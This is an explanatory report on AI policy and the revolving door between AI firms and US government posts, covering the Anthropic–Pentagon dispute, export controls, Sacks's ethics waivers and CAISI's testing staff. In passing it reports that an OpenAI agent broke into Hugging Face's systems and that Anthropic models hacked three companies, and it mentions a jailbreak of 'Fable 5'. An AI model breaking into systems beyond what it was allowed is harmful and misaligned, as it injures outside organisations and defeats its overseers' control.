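That summer, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican to run its government relations, which could have reassured the administration. Varnham O'Regan reported that the company called off the hire after internal discussions and promoted Sarah Heck instead. Hiring the Republican might not have helped much, because Anthropic was also opposing a White House-backed proposal to ban state AI regulation.

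The quarrel became public in October 2025, after Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay warning that AI systems could behave unpredictably. David Sacks called it fearmongering that damaged AI start-ups and accused the company of "regulatory capture". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Dario Amodei rejected the charge and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance.

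### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract that ruled out using the company's Claude models for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*. After months of talks, he told Anthropic that if it did not accept those terms, he would label it a supply-chain risk and force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production.

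After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026) quoted Ball, then at FAI, calling this "attempted corporate murder", because Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to give up their investments in Anthropic. In Defense One's *Pentagon's war on Anthropic based on 'dubious' legal thinking and ideology* (2026), a defence official responsible for information security called the designation "ideological".

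Amodei confirmed on 5 March that Anthropic had received formal notice of its designation as a supply chain risk, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk.'* (2026). The government had previously used the label only for foreign companies. The notice was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that he thought it was illegal but unlikely to cause much disruption. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to a post on longform.social.

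Relations improved in April, when Anthropic began discussing Mythos with the administration. The model is a better explanation for the improvement than the hiring of Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, which The Daily Beast linked to the change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Axios reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, shared his concern and helped reopen talks. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

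### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to submit powerful new models for a voluntary security review of up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department took two models off the market by means other than this review.

Just after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government that his staff had found a way to get around Fable 5's safety controls. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem. Bessent received the warning, although his department does not oversee AI testing.

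Amodei then spent a day in tense calls with officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises Politico's account, in which Amodei argued that the finding did not justify drastic action, while the officials thought Amazon had given them proof of a security threat. One official said afterwards that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

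The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026). Lutnick had signed the letter, which required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone in response.

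Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the order rested on one narrow jailbreak, and said less capable models could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

It sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and Cairncross and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, held meetings there. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order, writing that it took a useful tool away from people defending computer systems while Chinese models were only months behind. Sacks, who had by then stepped back from daily work at the White House, supported the order but said the problem "should be easily resolved."

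The order also hurt American allies. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been testing the model when a foreign government switched it off. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Ball told Axios that the decision showed officials no longer cared about the administration's programme to promote American AI abroad, which he had helped to create. Axios introduced him as a former Trump adviser, days before he announced his job at OpenAI. If he had already accepted the job, readers would have wanted to know, even though he was defending a competitor, because OpenAI also stood to lose if the government could withdraw a model by letter.

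The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that in early August the administration said it had finished the framework for voluntary reviews but did not publish it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, complained that companies needed clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House."

In April 2025 Anthropic urged the Commerce Department to use its export powers aggressively, saying that the "strategic window for export controls is now". It had also asked for controls on the weights of some models, and Chhabra had asked for limits on Chinese companies' access to American models. The June order was much broader than anything they had proposed because it applied to citizens of every other country. The government also published no rule beforehand. Still, the order relied on the same kind of power as the chip controls. In 2022, when Chhabra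 was at the NSC, the government had likewise notified Nvidia before publishing the chip rule. His experience may have helped Anthropic understand the June order.

### Access, insurance or a place where decisions are made

Many observers see the hires as a way to buy access. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) said the company was already skilled at dealing with Washington and was adding someone "who knows government." Ball's former boss, Michael Kratsios, still ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and had once sat on the board of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The Revolving Door Project names former FAI staff and fellows at the National Security Council, the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests OpenAI's models.

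But Ball would be an odd choice for a company that mainly wanted favours from Trump's staff. He had publicly attacked the administration over Anthropic, and two of the White House's leading AI advisers, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had stepped back or were about to leave. OpenAI also had lobbyists for this purpose, spending $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and another $660,000 on outside firms. Lind's contacts were more recent and probably more useful.

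Anthropic's appointments look more like insurance. A company that has angered the party in power may hire that party's former officials to get earlier warning of trouble, or to make current officials less willing to punish it. Liddell's appointment, the Republicans on Anthropic's advisory council and the company's use of Republican-backed lobbying firms fit this explanation.

If Anthropic recruited these advisers to protect itself from government action, they gave it little protection. Hegseth announced his designation of Anthropic the same month Liddell joined the board, and the government imposed the June controls after relations had improved in April. Anthropic's contacts may have helped to end the controls sooner, but officials also had practical reasons to end them, including the loss of a useful security tool and allies' anger.

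Some Trump supporters think the companies have gained too much influence. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic said its models had hacked into three companies. The White House did little in response. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Rozen and Alper of Reuters that there was "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff". But the White House treated Anthropic as mildly as OpenAI, even though the administration had punished Anthropic twice that year. The administration's general reluctance to regulate AI explains this more easily than either company's hiring does.

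Ball gives a different reason for his own move. He wrote that AI companies would shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and that he could not develop his ideas further from outside one. This explanation fits what he said before OpenAI approached him, though it is also a flattering way to describe taking a job at a rich company. In 2025 he told Statecraft that he had left the White House partly because it was a bad place to develop new ideas, and that carrying out the Action Plan needed people with other skills.

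In June, while he was preparing to join OpenAI, the Commerce Department used a single letter to force OpenAI's closest competitor to withdraw its best models. That counts against his view of where power lies.

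## Technology investors in the White House

David Sacks advised President Trump on AI while he was still a partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups, whereas Dean Ball and Thomas Lind left the White House before they went to work for an AI company. Two other senior advisers came from the industry. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. All three defended selling more American chips abroad, which Tarun Chhabra and his colleagues opposed.

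### How they entered and left

Sacks made his name at the payments company PayPal and later sold a start-up to Microsoft for $1.2 billion. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. On 5 December Trump announced that Sacks would guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency and lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), Fortune (2024) reported. Sacks had agreed to serve on condition that he could keep working at Craft, and started around inauguration day in January 2025.

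Krishnan managed products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter before he joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2021 and opened its London office, according to Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. Trump announced his appointment as senior policy adviser for AI in December 2024. Krishnan left at the end of June 2026. He planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. If he does, he will have moved from government to an institute, as several of Biden's chip officials did.

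Kratsios has entered government from the technology industry twice. He was chief of staff at Thiel Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's firm, before becoming deputy chief technology officer in Trump's first administration, according to Fortune (2024). He later became chief technology officer, went to Scale AI after that term, and returned in 2025 as director of OSTP, the White House science office. That June, Meta agreed to pay about $15 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, Axios (2025) reported. Anyone who still held Scale shares could have gained, but the deal had no obvious connection with chip policy.

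### The 130-day rule

Sacks was a special government employee, a category Congress created so that agencies could get temporary help from outside experts. These employees may serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. A day counts if the government pays for it or if the employee does more than trivial work. Because their service is short, they face looser ethics rules. They can keep a private job and, unlike regular staff, can take pay from a private employer for time spent on government work.

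Sacks had asked to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. A year has about 260 working days, so his Washington days alone would bring him to roughly the 130-day limit. He could stay within it for a full year only if he did almost no government work on his Silicon Valley days.

In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had served. Warren's office (2025) calculated that 167 business days had passed since the inauguration. Craft had said that Sacks split his weeks to stay under the limit, and the White House said he counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto czar. The Revolving Door Project points out that special government employees count their own days and that there is no mechanism to remove someone who stays too long.

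Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time. An administration official confirmed his departure to Mitchell (2026), whose article, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he had not served his 130 days consecutively. His fourteen months in the job do not prove that he exceeded the limit, because a new 365-day period allows more days. Determining whether he did would require a list of the days he worked.

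Sacks then became co-chair of PCAST with Kratsios, though Trump had already picked him to lead the council in December 2024 and Warren had addressed him as its chair in March 2025. PCAST can only make recommendations, but Sacks said the role would let him advise on a wider range of technology. The council's other members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were still advising the president on AI then, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026).

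### What the waivers allowed

A federal conflict-of-interest law would normally have kept Sacks out of decisions that affected his investments, so the White House issued him two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI.

The White House signed the crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. By then Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his own. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that they had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana. Sacks kept hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies through Craft. These made up less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. In the waiver, the White House concluded that they were "not so substantial" as to affect the integrity of his work, but acknowledged that his decisions could change their value.

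A percentage is an odd test for someone so rich, because even a small share of his assets can be a large sum. Fortune (2025) estimated his net worth at $2 billion. If his investment assets were about that large, 3.8 percent would be $76 million. Fortune, however, argued that his wealth made it unlikely that he had come to Washington mainly to enrich himself. It also asked whether the country would rather have AI policy shaped by an investor who understood the technology or by a politician who did not.

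The AI waiver let Sacks work on AI policy while he and Craft sold holdings in large AI companies, including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. It gave the same reasoning for the stakes he kept. The New York Times dates this waiver to March 2025 too, but the White House memo appeared online only on 13 June. In between, Sacks negotiated a large sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, when the public could not yet check the waiver's terms. His lawyers deny he ever lacked an ethics letter on AI, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*.

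Sacks has said that the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, approved his waivers. The crypto waiver, however, states only that the White House consulted the office and that "the waiver decision is within the sound discretion of the agency," meaning the White House. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren asked what the office had recommended and noted that Trump had fired its director.

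Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked objective analysis and amounted to a promise not to prosecute Sacks.

### The investigation of his holdings

The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* reported on 30 November 2025 that Sacks had 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft. It linked 449 of them to AI. The AI waiver had listed only 11 of those as AI interests and classified the other 438 as software or hardware companies.

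Both ways of counting have problems. The Times included companies that promoted AI products on their websites, as a great many software companies did by 2025. Few of them would have gained much from a change in chip policy. But the waiver classified Palantir, which advertises AI-powered automation, as an ordinary software company, along with 41 companies that had AI in their names. It also said that many of the software companies would probably come to rely on AI, which was a reason to examine those companies more closely, since the waiver was meant to cover Sacks's future decisions.

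The White House said Sacks had sold or begun to sell "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might raise a conflict. That figure is consistent with the Times's count only if the White House did not consider most of the 449 to be potential conflicts. The filings do not give the value of the stakes he kept or the dates of his sales, so outsiders cannot tell whether he made or lost money by serving.

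Sacks said on his podcast, *All-In*, that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. Selling his stakes in AI companies may well have cost him money if their value kept rising, but that does not answer the question about the ones he kept.

David Sacks's lawyers accused the New York Times of misunderstanding what a special government employee is and of playing down similar or worse conflicts among Democrats with the same status, such as Biden's adviser Anita Dunn, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'*. The comparison is fair as far as the status goes, since both parties have used it, but the Times based its case on the number of companies Sacks had invested in while he influenced policy for their industry. The newspaper stood by its reporting.

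The podcast *All-In* planned to host the July 2025 event at which Trump presented his AI Action Plan. Under one proposal, sponsors would each pay $1 million for access to a private reception. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a second host so that the administration would not seem to endorse the podcast. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that the reception never took place and that *All-In* lost money on the event.

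### Selling chips to the Emirates and China

Sacks and Huang had not met before Sacks joined the administration, but they became close in spring 2025, three people who knew them told the Times. Sacks opposed Biden-era limits on chip exports, including rules that made it hard for foreign companies to buy American chips for data centres. In May, the month the administration withdrew the diffusion rule, he went to the Middle East and reached a deal to send 500,000 AI chips to the Emirates, most of them Nvidia's. Analysts estimated that Nvidia could make up to $200 billion. Some White House officials feared that China would get access to the chips through the Emirates.

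Sacks and Huang then made their case to Trump for selling chips to China, and he cleared Nvidia to do so in an Oval Office meeting that July. Nvidia told the Times that its main contact on foreign sales was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which suggests that Sacks was not its only contact in the administration.

In January 2026, when the administration set terms for selling China Nvidia's H200, Kratsios defended the policy to the House Science Committee. He called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said Nvidia's best products would stay off limits. He also pointed to the limit on quantities and said Chinese companies could not use the chips in data centres abroad. When a Democrat raised nuclear weapons design, Kratsios replied that the Chinese "already have access to chips that can work on all these," according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales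 to China*.

Members of both parties criticised the sales at another House hearing that day. Oren Cass, the conservative economist, testified that business executives seemed to have reshaped US policy for short-term profit. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, supported the change, saying it would help keep American technology the standard.

### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it with support from senators of both parties. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the House did not.

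In September, Sacks was already urging senators to remove the Act from the defence bill, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back On Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). By November, the White House's legislative staff had joined him and were calling Republican leaders in the House, Axios reported. Congress left the Act out of the bill in December, after Huang met Trump and members of Congress. Nvidia also lobbied hard against the Act, so it is difficult to say how much Sacks influenced the result.

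The two sides disagreed about whether chips were scarce. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said supply was limited, so every advanced chip sold abroad was one Americans could not use. Kratsios had said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quoted him in arguing that the Act would solve a problem that did not exist. It also argued that the paperwork could delay deliveries to American customers too. The administration also warned that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

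Anthropic's complaint of a shortage in April 2025 and Nvidia's own talk of unmet demand in November 2026 both support Carson's premise.

The administration had opposed the idea but soon adopted part of it in its January 2026 rule on the H200, which also protected American buyers from delays. The Commerce Department can drop that condition by changing the rule, whereas only Congress could have repealed the Act.

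### Which companies gained

The link between Sacks's policies and his investments is weakest for chips. Nvidia was the main winner from foreign sales, but the Times does not report that he owned its shares, and Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings had benefited from the Emirates deal. The Times argued that spreading Nvidia's technology would expand the AI industry and so help his investments. That is possible but indirect, and foreign sales could also have hurt them. American start-ups need computing power, and the GAIN AI Act might have made it cheaper by putting them ahead of Chinese buyers. Sacks opposed the act, even though Amazon and Microsoft had welcomed changes to it.

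He had a more direct interest in other policies.

| Policy Sacks supported | Main beneficiaries | His known interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to the Emirates and China | Nvidia and other chipmakers | Indirect, if a larger AI industry raised the value of his start-ups |
| Defeat of the GAIN AI Act | Nvidia and its rival AMD | None obvious; start-ups that buy computing power might have lost |
| AI Action Plan's support for military drones | Defence technology companies | Stakes in Anduril, Firestorm Labs and Swarm Aero |
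| December 2025 order against state AI laws | AI developers | Stakes in many companies that sell AI products |
| GENIUS Act on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency | Stablecoin issuers and their suppliers | Craft's 7.8 percent of BitGo |

BitGo is the strongest case. It serves stablecoin issuers, advertised that its services fitted the new law, and filed to go public two months after the bill passed. Craft's stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation, though part of that belonged to Craft's other investors. Hoffman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo, but a law that enlarges a market helps the companies already in it.

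The drone example is weaker. Anduril won a $159 million Army contract for night-vision goggles shortly after the Action Plan appeared, but it said it had worked with the Army before. No one has reported that Ball, who had the final say over much of the plan's wording, had such a stake, and military use of AI is an obvious subject for a national strategy.

Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former firm, gained most clearly from the order against state AI laws. It had lobbied for the order for months, and Krishnan and Sacks worked for the same aim inside the White House. Whether Krishnan gained personally depends on what financial interests he kept when he left the firm. He may have worked for the order simply because he still shared the partners' beliefs.

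### The case for building on American chips

These advisers regarded exports as a security policy because they judged the race with China by how widely American AI was used. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan said the goal was for most of the world to use the American "stack" of chips, models and applications. Sacks similarly defined winning as a world that "consolidates around" American AI companies. They argued that if the United States refuses to sell, customers will buy from Huawei, and the revenue will help Huawei improve its chips. A country that has built its data centres and software around American technology will find it expensive to switch.

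This argument is stronger for the Emirates than for China. The Emirates have no chip industry to protect, so they might stay dependent on American chips for a long time. Beijing wants to replace those chips, as its restrictions on the H200 showed. Huawei also had few chips to offer other countries, judging by the production estimates that David Feith later gave the Senate.

Kratsios's defence of the H200 is in tension with the argument that selling it would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia chips. If the chip was too weak to help China much, it was also less likely to persuade those developers to stay. An official could answer that a chip can be good enough to compete with Huawei's but not with those in American data centres. The policy then depends on finding that middle range and adjusting it as Huawei improves.

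People with no stake in Nvidia have also wanted to keep China dependent on American technology. Janet Yellen's Treasury made a similar case in 2022, and Saif Khan had proposed civilian chip sales in 2021. Sacks could therefore have reached his position without a financial motive, just as Chhabra could have supported controls without a job offer.

### Sacks and the officials who tightened the controls

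The two groups had different kinds of interest. After leaving office, Chhabra went to work for a company that gained from his policies, and critics can only guess whether he had expected to work there. Sacks owned his stakes while he was making policy. His waivers listed the companies but not the value of his stakes, which was still more than officials usually disclose about future jobs.

Khan and Ben Buchanan had a better record of independent opinion than Sacks, because both had published their views on computing power before they entered government. Sacks came to export controls as an investor and, according to Hoffman, developed his thinking by talking to many people, including Huang. This makes it more plausible that Nvidia influenced him in office, through argument and access rather than money. The NSC staff who wrote the 2022 controls also had informal contacts with AI developers,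 whose interests were opposed to Nvidia's.

After Sacks and Krishnan left, the administration tightened the controls with its November 2026 rule on remote access. The timing fits the view that the two men had held back tighter controls. But by then Nvidia was caught up in a smuggling scandal and American models had become much more dangerous in the wrong hands, so officials might have tightened the rules even if both had stayed.

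## The federal AI testing centre and the companies it tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government, and the people best qualified to do this are often those who have built such models. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left for Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, came from a non-profit and led the centre's safety work. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Collin Burns left Anthropic to run the centre in April 2026 and lost the job within days.

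### What the centre does

The Commerce Department set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

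Developers submit their models voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do so in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. Testers mainly check whether a model can help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons.

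Good tests are hard to design. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. A tester who did not look at every step could miss a huge mistake along the way, he said in La Nación's version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

People with the skills to test AI can earn far more at the companies than at the centre. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre needed money to attract talented people for "tours of duty," according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre's budget was $10 million, the same as in the two previous years and about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A House bill would raise that to $20 million a year, though its sponsor,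 Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million.

A tour of duty is a revolving door by design, because people are expected to join the government for a few years and then go back to better-paid work. Their most likely employers are the companies whose models they have tested.

Those companies have their own reasons to want an independent centre. They give it unreleased models that lack safeguards, and a tester who moved to a competitor could take valuable knowledge along. They also use the centre's findings to defend themselves, which does little good if people suspect that the testers favour the company. During the June 2026 dispute over its models, Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong," as Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal.

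The centre's duties make independence harder. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls the centre the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and lists opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology among its tasks. The centre also assesses Chinese models for security flaws, and American developers benefit when it finds them. It would therefore have reasons to be on good terms with American companies even if none of its staff had ever worked for one.

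### Elizabeth Kelly

Kelly worked on Biden's National Economic Council before she ran the institute. As director, she announced the August 2024 agreements, which gave the government access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. She joined Anthropic as head of beneficial deployments in March 2025.

She took a paid job at a company she had dealt with in office, which is the usual form of the revolving door. But the agreements are weak evidence of a favour, because NIST described the same kind of access for Anthropic and OpenAI. A better test would be whether the institute was more lenient with Anthropic's models than with OpenAI's, which would require the full results and the discussions behind them. The change of administration also gave her an ordinary reason to look for work.

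Judging by her job title, Anthropic hired Kelly to find good uses for its models, not to get them through government tests. She would still have known a good deal about how the institute worked, and perhaps about what it had found in OpenAI's models. When The Daily Beast wrote about Biden officials at Anthropic, it mentioned her White House job but not her post at the institute, where she had been in charge of testing her future employer's models.

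### Paul Christiano

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. METR, the evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, began as part of the Center.

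Paul Christiano joined the AI Safety Institute in April 2024. SiliconANGLE (2024) named four other recruits, who came from universities and other parts of the government. Of the five, only Christiano had worked at a leading AI company.

He once lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked at OpenAI, and later served on Anthropic's oversight body. He left that body when he entered government, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

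In September 2026 he made a different choice about OpenAI. Financial News reports that he had left CAISI but remained a technical adviser at a Commerce Department safety office. The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him, says he is a senior adviser at CAISI, and its account is probably more reliable. He therefore advises the testing centre while helping to oversee a company it tests.

Christiano's new post is as a director of OpenAI's foundation, not a job at the company. The foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI's business and owns a large stake in it. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the foundation says he will only observe the company's board, without a vote. He also sits on the foundation's safety committee. An agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general lets that committee halt the release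 of a model.

A director with this power could make OpenAI safer in ways that a government adviser could not, because CAISI's agreements are voluntary. But some researchers doubted that the company would obey the committee in a crisis. One pointed out that much of the danger arises while a company trains a model and uses it internally, before there is a release to stop.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) said he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety work, and that outsiders should judge developers by results they could check.

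In the discussion below the statement, he said that he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and still owned none. He also confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement for departing staff, which restricted criticism of OpenAI, and that he had never addressed this publicly. If the agreement still bound him when he entered government, he would have had a conflict of interest that a list of shareholdings would not reveal, because he had promised not to disparage a company whose models his institute tested.

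Another researcher once affiliated with OpenAI argued that AI companies had captured the AI safety field, and that Christiano was committing himself not to speak honestly about them. A more sympathetic commenter thought Christiano had already given up speaking out publicly when he joined the government. The commenter considered it useful for some experts to work inside powerful institutions while others remain free to criticise them.

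To limit the conflict, Christiano will stay out of all OpenAI matters at CAISI and out of all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. This broad recusal should stop him from going easy on OpenAI or using the centre's tests against its competitors. It also prevents the centre from using one of its most experienced people for its main work. He could still advise on general testing methods, which would affect OpenAI and every other developer.

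### Collin Burns and the directors who followed

Burns had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024. He started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. It had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The article originally said that he would leave the centre, but Mitchell later removed that statement. Both accounts can be true if Burns began work before finishing his paperwork. They differ mainly over who made the decision, for which the Post's anonymous sources blamed the White House.

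The department said only that it had decided to "move in a different direction." The Post's sources said it did so because officials were worried about Burns's work for Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military uses of its models, and because some senior White House figures had not known about his selection. Dean Ball, by then outside government, was sure that Anthropic was the cause and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal." He said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country to take the job.

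If Ball is right about the stock, Burns had already dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest. He would still have had friends at Anthropic, and perhaps a high opinion of its work. The administration could have kept him out of decisions about the company, though that would have been awkward because Anthropic was one of the main partners of the centre he was to direct. But the reported objection was to Anthropic's quarrel with the government, and nobody seems to have objected to his earlier job at OpenAI. His removal therefore looks more like a test of political loyalty than an effort to protect fair testing. The same White House had let David Sacks keep stakes in hundreds of technology companies while he shaped AI policy.

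Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, was a scientist from outside the AI industry. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reports that he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent almost four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Fall was in charge when Anthropic cited the centre's view of its safeguards in June. Critics could easily have dismissed that view if Burns had still been director.

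Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had announced him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had just become head of NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

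By then the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The White House was also taking more control of the centre. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry or to punish a company it dislikes. Cairncross, who was involved in the June dispute with Anthropic, would supervise testers whose findings could support or undermine controls on a company's models.

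### Whether testers differ from policy advisers

A tester can favour a single company, unlike the officials behind the 2022 chip controls, which helped every American developer. The tester could skip a difficult test, accept a weak fix, describe a serious flaw in mild terms or be unusually strict with the company's competitors.

Testers also know different secrets from policy officials. Tarun Chhabra left the White House knowing how the government made its decisions about China. Someone who leaves CAISI for an AI company may know how a competitor's unreleased model behaves without its safeguards. An employer might want that information even if the tester had been fair while in government.

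AI testers are in one respect easier to hold to account than the officials behind chip controls, because another team can repeat a test on the same model, but nobody can observe how the years since 2022 would have gone without the controls. Experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and users may find flaws soon after a model's release, as Amazon's staff did with Fable 5. But outsiders can repeat a test only if they know what it involved, and CAISI had revealed little about how it evaluates language models even before it stopped publishing, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

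Testers who hope for a job at an AI company may still be strict, because these companies employ people to find flaws in their models and someone who misses obvious ones is a poor candidate. The OpenAI Foundation praised Christiano as an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. An ambitious tester may therefore have good reason to find every problem, but also some reason to report it privately to avoid embarrassing a future employer.

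As long as test results stay secret, a tester who might later work for an AI company is a greater concern than a policy adviser who might do the same. If the centre published its methods and most of its findings, a tester's work would be easier to check than an adviser's. It could not publish everything, because some results would help people build weapons or break into computers.

The risk also depends on the kind of tie. Kelly took a paid job at a company she had dealt with, so the concern is what she did before she left government. Christiano has no OpenAI shares, but he has a duty to the foundation while he is still a government adviser. Burns's tie was in the past, and he had reportedly given up the money that went with it. He probably had the easiest conflict to manage, but he was the only one of the three to lose a post over it.

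Banning people like Burns would still leave the centre dependent on the companies, because testers who had never worked on advanced models would have to rely more on developers to explain how the models behave and which tests matter. A centre full of former Anthropic and OpenAI staff would understand the models, but it might share the companies' assumptions about which risks are acceptable.

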